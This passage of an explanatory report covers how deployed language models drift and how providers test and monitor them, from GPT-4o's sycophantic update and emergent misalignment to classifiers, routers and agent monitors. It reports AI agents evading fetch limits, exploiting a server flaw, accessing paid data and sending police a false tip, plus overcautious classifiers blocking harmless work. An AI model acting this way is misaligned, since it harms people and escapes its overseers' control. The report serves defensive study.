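Suppose two changes each add 10 points to the weight on clicks. When the developer tests either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but when both are applied, training starts to favour flattery.

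Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and expert staff spent time talking to the model. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the update, but this was weak evidence that the answers had improved, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up clicks and the training had rewarded the model for attracting them.

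Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder reports instead that the team responsible for tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the user trial than to the doubts of people who had used the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

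The GPT-4o update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout those days would have used the old model, the new one, and the new one with different instructions, all under the same name. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

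OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

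The new rules still work only if someone checks for the right fault. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched that autumn, and OpenAI investigated only after users complained that the model was overfamiliar.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

When businesses fine-tune a model for their own work, even harmless data can cause side effects. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

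| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training on answers that always help may have worked against their tendency to refuse. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%.

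Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same weakness. Kaplan trained two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on correct medical advice. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points when its reasoning was off. These figures are rough because they come from only 35 requests and weren't among the comparisons Kaplan had planned.

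### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could also cause harmful behaviour outside the training task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws and not mention them. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same flawed code did not have it either if the user in the training examples had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

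Later work has confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliably in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its score for deception by 23 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects behaviour so widely. A business can't yet predict from its training data alone whether its model will be affected.

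Narrow training can also make a model contradict itself from one run to the next. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 short questions that either had high stakes or a clear answer. They collected 20 answers to each question, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

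H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and e^H is the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy. For a model that never contradicts itself, e^H is 1. If an assistant advises against ibuprofen in 15 answers and approves it in 5, H is 0.56 and e^H is about 1.75.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When the researchers asked this version to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Some of this inconsistency may reflect general damage to the model, since it also lost 16 points on a maths test. But other narrowly trained versions kept their maths scores and still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did.

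Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can also behave well until a prompt resembles its training data. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt required answers formatted as Python strings.

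The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This is an extreme form of sensitivity to rewording, and a test that contains none of the cues will miss the problem.

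Few businesses would train on data this bad, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

### Drift that appears when reasoning is off

Kaplan's study, published in October 2026, shows that the reasoning setting can also hide a change in behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from that of fine-tuning in general.

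The main test measured self-interest by whether a model turned down money, access or influence it didn't need for its task. It had 30 questions, each in six wordings. Another model classified the answers, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources counted as aligned. The other tests covered accepting human oversight, refusing harmful requests and giving safe medical advice.

Kaplan had 40 versions and settings of the models answer every self-interest question twice to measure how much scores vary by chance. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

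The minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would find 80% of the time, was 3.2 points for Qwen with reasoning on at a 75% harmful share. With reasoning off, Qwen's answers varied more, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 6.5 to 8 points.

The first three rows of the table show the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice. The last two rows show the share of answers to new medical questions that were harmful.

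| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

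When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning on fell by 1.2 points. In a second training run with a different random seed, it fell by 2.3 points. Both changes are within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. Readings of the model's internal activations had also moved most of the way towards those of the version trained only on harmful advice.

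A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% share, the fall was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points when Kaplan capped the model's reasoning at 256 tokens, which was usually too few for it to finish. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but less reliably.

Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, reasoning could push every version's score towards 100%, leaving less room for differences, but this effect can't account for a gap of 30 points.

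A test result for a reasoning model is therefore evidence only about the reasoning setting used in the test. If the pharmacy tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, the result is little evidence of what customers will see. A router that varies the reasoning effort could make the problem appear for some customers but not others on the same day. Developers should test every reasoning setting that the service uses, including any used only at busy times.

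Developers also need to examine each behaviour separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged the scores for seven kinds of behaviour and found no clear change after fully harmful training, although the score for one of them, self-interest, had fallen by about 18 points.

Fine-tuning on correct advice caused a different problem in Qwen. With reasoning on, this version failed at least once on 30% of the test questions because it used up its 8,000 tokens before answering. The unmodified model almost never failed this way. In a deployed service, a customer might wait a long time and get no answer.

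The study has important limits. Both models are small, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones. Kaplan contaminated the data on purpose, did not test any provider's updates, and trained most versions only once. Harmful answers are unlikely to make up three-quarters of a business's training data. At the more plausible share of 25%, the self-interest result with reasoning off was too uncertain to count as a change. But 8% of the medical answers were harmful, and that is probably an underestimate, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

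### When customers fine-tune a provider's model

When a business fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, both companies have some responsibility for testing it. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes two automatic checks on its Azure cloud. The first screens the training data and stops the job if content in categories such as violence or self-harm exceeds a set severity level. The second tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company also checks all fine-tuned models.

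These checks look for recognisably harmful content. They don't test whether a pharmacy's assistant gives correct and consistent advice about ibuprofen, so the customer has to do that. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to start with 50 good examples and evaluate the results themselves.

Screening fine-tuning data for harmful content can't prevent the side effects of harmless examples, and it can miss deliberate attacks. In 2023, OpenAI's filter flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. Filters have probably improved since, but the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience first. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 87.3% of the test requests received the highest harmfulness rating.

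The provider's checks can be inconsistent too. A customer reported on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued a fix. This is only one customer's experience, but it shows why businesses should keep their own test results.

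OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations*. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. A customer who finds a fault after 6 January will therefore have to work around it with the system prompt or a monitor, or move to another model. OpenAI also scheduled the shutdown of its Evals platform, which customers could use for testing, for 30 November 2026 and pointed them to Promptfoo instead.

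### Which mitigations work

The best-measured mitigation is to mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of its answers that got the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the share to 19.7%, removing a little under half of the increase. Adding 1,000 worked no better.

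Mixing in harmless data may also reduce contradictions. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers with a political slant, and it became less consistent. When they added ordinary data to the training set, the model's consistency returned to normal, though they ran only a few trials. But both results come from tests without cues from the training data. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, such cues could still trigger misbehaviour after good data was mixed in.

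Further training on good data has a similar limit. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model already trained on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With the Python prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

The evidence for limiting how much training changes the weights is less direct. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals more, but more passes through the data didn't always weaken them further. Kaplan cites a study of one image-and-text agent in which misalignment grew with the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that many developers train instead of the whole model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that even the smallest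 adapters can produce emergent misalignment. In the replication attempt with 12 open models, stopping training early removed emergent misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. Gentler training is a sensible default, but developers still need to test the model.

Retesting can stop a business from deploying a bad model, though it doesn't repair the model. Kaplan recommends training one version with the questionable part of the data and one without it, then comparing both with the unmodified model. Each model should answer every question twice with reasoning on and twice with it off. For Kaplan's 180 self-interest prompts, this makes 2,160 answers, which is manageable for most businesses.

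The pharmacy would need its own questions about medicines, hard enough that the unmodified model gets some of them wrong, because if every version scores nearly 100%, the test can't show much difference between them. It should also put some questions in the same format as its training examples, because Dubiński and colleagues found faults this way that ordinary tests had missed.

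## Screening live conversations and actions with classifiers and routers

A fault that pre-release tests miss will reach customers unless something checks the service during use. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with classifiers, which are usually much smaller than the model they monitor. The service acts on any text that a classifier scores above a set threshold.

### Where the checks happen

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy assistant, "I've had twelve ibuprofen today and my stomach hurts. Can I take one more?" An input check can score this message before the model answers. It's quick because the message is short, and it can prevent a bad answer. But it can't take the answer into account, and many questions that look risky get good answers.

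An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model before it finishes. It catches bad answers to questions that looked harmless, although the customer may already have read part of the answer. The operator can reduce this risk by holding back the latest text. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the service holds back the latest 100, the customer sees the text two seconds later and never sees the last 100 tokens written before a stop.

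A review of the whole conversation can happen minutes or weeks later. Since nobody is waiting for it, the operator can use a larger, slower model and compare conversations. Every night, the pharmacy could collect the day's answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets and count how many approved taking them together. This would reveal contradictions between the answers given to different customers, but too late for those who got the bad ones. The operator also has to store the conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms.

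When a check flags a problem, the service can block the answer, have the model rewrite it under stricter instructions, hand the request to another model or alert a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. The customer who has taken twelve ibuprofen needs urgent advice whether or not the classifier is right, so handing the conversation to a model that handles emergencies well is much better than blocking it. Closing someone's account or calling the emergency services requires stronger evidence.

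### Why most flags for rare problems are false

Suppose 0.15% of a million conversations involve a real problem, and a classifier detects 95% of those cases with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It correctly flags 1,425 of the 1,500 real cases, but it also flags about 4,990 of the 998,500 harmless conversations, so only 22% of its flags are right. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of all conversations would be lower.

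This percentage is the classifier's precision. If π is the share of real cases, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the formula is:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Precision falls quickly as the problem gets rarer. If only 0.01% of conversations were real cases, the same classifier would have a precision of about 2%.

Adding a second check helps a lot. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier reads only the conversations that the first one flagged, keeps 90% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false ones:

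| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,425 | about 1,280 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 4,990 | about 250 |
| Precision | 22% | 84% |
| Share of real cases detected | 95% | 85.5% |

The second classifier reads only 0.64% of the traffic, so it can use more compute per conversation than the first. If it uses 40 times as much, running both in sequence takes about 3% of the compute needed to run the second on everything. By filtering the first classifier's flags, it would also cut staff review time from about 535 hours to 128, at five minutes per flag.

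This arrangement misses about 140 more cases. The operator can catch some of them by making the first check more sensitive. If that check detected 99% of real cases with a false alarm rate of 2%, the two checks together would detect 89%, but precision would fall to 57% and the second classifier would have to read more than three times as many conversations.

Operators should also measure the second check on conversations that the first one flagged, because the harmless conversations that reach it resemble dangerous ones. Examples include a nurse's question about maximum doses or a novelist's overdose scene. A classifier that clears 95% of ordinary conversations may clear far fewer of these. If it cleared only half of them, precision would be 34% instead of 84%.

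False alarms make a service inconsistent for its users. If false alarms were spread evenly, at a rate of 0.5% per conversation, someone who has 20 harmless conversations a month would have about a 10% chance of at least one. In practice, most customers will get none because the false alarms will be concentrated on a few users, such as a nurse.

### How well deployed systems work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few deployed systems with published figures for detection, refusals and computing overhead. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what the classifiers should allow and block, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier screens the input and another scores the output as it is generated. In the January 2025 paper that introduced the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers tested them with 10,000 automatically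 generated jailbreaks designed to extract dangerous information about weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

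Their successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses two stages. The first stage screens all traffic with a check that needs little compute. This check includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. Suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier, which needs more compute. It reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. The researchers reported that the system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and stood up well to more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

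These figures come from the company that built the system and apply to a narrow set of very dangerous topics. Broader filters interrupt far more people. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, included classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Sessions and requests are different units, but that difference can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 0.05%. If 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, 0.1% were dangerous and the classifiers caught all of those, 98% of the flagged sessions would still be harmless.

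Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. The classifiers seem to have been hard to defeat. A bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes about 440 sessions in which an AI investigator tried to get harmful help from it with the safeguards on. The classifiers triggered in over half of them. The others aren't necessarily failures, because the model can also refuse by itself.

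In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models take longer to answer but, according to OpenAI, follow safety guidelines more consistently. The router chooses a model for each message, so a user can get one reply from GPT-4o and the next from GPT-5.

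Routing is a sensible use of an imprecise classifier, because a false alarm gives the user a slower and perhaps more careful answer instead of a refusal. But users who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner complained about being switched to another model without notice. The announcement didn't include a detection rate, false alarm rate or cost, and OpenAI's later figures for live traffic don't separate the effect of the router from the effect of new training.

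### How Fable 5's safeguards changed its answers

Fable 5's classifiers send most flagged requests to a weaker model. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the apps told users whenever a request was rerouted. Rerouting is more useful than a refusal, but answers under one product name then come from models of different ability.

Routing can also affect the rest of a conversation after one flagged message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. The same message may then trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation.

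Text the user didn't write can cause the switch, because the classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, saved memories and web search results. Two people who ask the same question can get answers from different models if only one person's search returns a page about toxins. Anthropic also runs such checks on Opus 5 and 5.5, and is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce false alarms. This may well make the checks more accurate, but identical requests would then be treated differently depending on who sends them.

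The effect also differs between products. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. In its API, a flagged request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. The API returns a normal response that lists the refusal as the reason for stopping, so a pharmacy whose software doesn't check for this might show its customers an empty reply. For some categories, including biology, the pharmacy also pays for the blocked request.

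Changes to the safeguards and to access also made the service drift over time, without any new version of the model:

| Date in 2026 | What changed for users of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone because of US export controls |
| 1 July | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests |
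| 6 August | A retrained biology classifier lets many more health questions through |

The July change shows how a fix for one problem can cause false alarms elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as minor and reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but interrupted routine programming and debugging more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to other attacks.

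Anthropic sets the threshold so low that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra caution a "safety margin". An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually reaches only material within the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. However, the service is worse for everyone whose work falls within the margin.

The August change narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, while questions about virology,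 toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, and false alarms may not have fallen by the same amount. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rates from before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

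The pharmacy's ibuprofen question could have gone to Opus 4.8 in June and stayed with Fable 5 in August. The August update also reached Anthropic's own platform before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, so for a while the answer could have depended on which cloud the pharmacy used. A customer who wants steady behaviour from a model like this needs to record which model wrote each answer. The apps label the answers, and the API's response object shows when a fallback happened.

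### Safeguards that users couldn't see

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards made the model give worse answers without notifying users. It applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the original passage from the system card. The methods included changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

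Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without similar precautions. It had disclosed the policy, but in a 319-page document, and users had no way to tell when an answer had been weakened.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their posts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling" and said it made Anthropic look "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

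Hidden degradation also makes a service much harder to measure and correct. Users who see a refusal or a switch to another model can rephrase the question, go elsewhere or report a mistake. If the service quietly gives a worse answer instead, they can't tell whether the safeguard or an ordinary model failure caused it, so false alarms go unreported and the company learns less about them. A researcher who tests the model on an affected topic will unknowingly publish a score lowered by the safeguard. Although 0.03% is a small share, it is 300 requests in every million, and users can't be sure whether theirs are affected.

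In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, the company said, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". But the company concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

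A day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It updated the system card on 11 June to match. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. This is a drawback, but false alarms are much easier to correct when users can see them.

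The change addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy better than Howard's complaint about power, because Anthropic still decides who can use its best model for this research. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

### Checking what agents do

A bad answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly through tool calls. These are requests for other software to do something, such as submit a form or send an email. A live monitor can check each call before it runs, while a review the next day comes too late to stop it.

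Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve hundreds of actions. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.5% per action and a task takes 200 actions, about 63% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The rate would have to fall to about 0.005% per action for only 1% of these tasks to be interrupted. A sensible operator therefore lets harmless actions such as reading a page go ahead and applies strict checks only to actions that are hard to undo.

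Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that such checks have to catch. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal impact, and said that in most of them the model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

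On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

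The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, so it had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A classifier that looks for harmful text could easily have missed this message, which is polite and contains nothing dangerous. To catch it, a monitor would have needed evidence that the site was real and that the model had seen nothing. A classifier for escapes from a test environment might also have missed it, since the task was to visit web pages. A simpler rule requiring a person to approve any form sent to an outside organisation would have stopped it without any judgement about the text.

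The link-shortening cases are also difficult because each request to a shortening service looks ordinary. A monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the request with the limit that the model had just run into, so it has to check the sequence of actions as well as each action on its own.

Searching old records can find incidents that live checks missed, but only if the search covers the right records and looks for the right thing. Anthropic searched its records for an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan had overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there,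 dating from January.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for a closer reading. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is reassuring, but four is too few to estimate how many the search would miss. A scan for serious break-ins may also miss a false tip submitted through a web form.

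All these incidents happened in tests or in Anthropic's internal use, so they don't show how often customers' agents misbehave. The cybersecurity tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. In response to the October cases, Anthropic began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches these behaviours reliably. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in AI developers' systems for monitoring their own agents.

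If the pharmacy lets its assistant reorder medicines, it can divide the checks the same way. The assistant can look up stock and opening hours without a check on every step. Before the assistant places or cancels an order, the software should compare the order with the customer's prescription and ask the customer to confirm it. A pharmacist should approve anything that doesn't match, and a daily review of orders can reveal patterns, such as the assistant repeatedly confusing one medicine with another.

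## Using internal signals to detect unreliable answers and shifts in character

A classifier that screens text can miss a wrong answer that sounds reasonable. If the pharmacy assistant guesses the maximum daily dose of a medicine, the guess may be as fluent as a statement of fact. But the model may give a different dose when asked again, and its internal activations may differ from those behind a well-supported answer. Activations can also show that the model has drifted from its usual character over a long conversation.

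### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a test for confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model might name the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a slightly different protein on the next.

The tester collects ten answers to the same question. A second model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The tester then computes the entropy of the groups. The simplest version uses the formula that Graham and colleagues later applied to contradictions. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives up to three different maximum doses in ten answers:

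| Split of the ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.64 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would give the most common dose in the second case and send the customer to a pharmacist in the third.

Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of open models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on exact wording. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers, such as when it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

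Ten answers can also be too few. If the assistant approves the ibuprofen on 10% of runs, there is about a 35% chance that all ten answers will advise caution, which would make the entropy zero.

### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all match the model's main answer and are all wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, compared with 0.88 on other errors. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, so it is more useful to know how common these errors are.

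Confident errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using runs by several people. In 28% of the distinct cases, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them. Shuffling the options changed many answers, so some of this agreement came from the order of the options. On competition maths, where the model had to supply its own number, its confident errors often varied more.

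Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so customers would still be better off. But when a reasoning model is wrong, disagreement between its answers is a less dependable warning.

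The method also takes a lot of computation, because generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and grouping them adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's activations. A probe trained this way learns to predict uncertainty, so it will probably miss self-consistent errors too. Training probes on whether answers are true can work better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions.

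### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reads a token's activations at one layer, usually thousands of numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a fixed offset. Suppose there are only three activations, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and an offset of −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, and adding the offset gives 1.0. The resulting score is 0.73, so a service with a threshold of 0.6 would flag that token.

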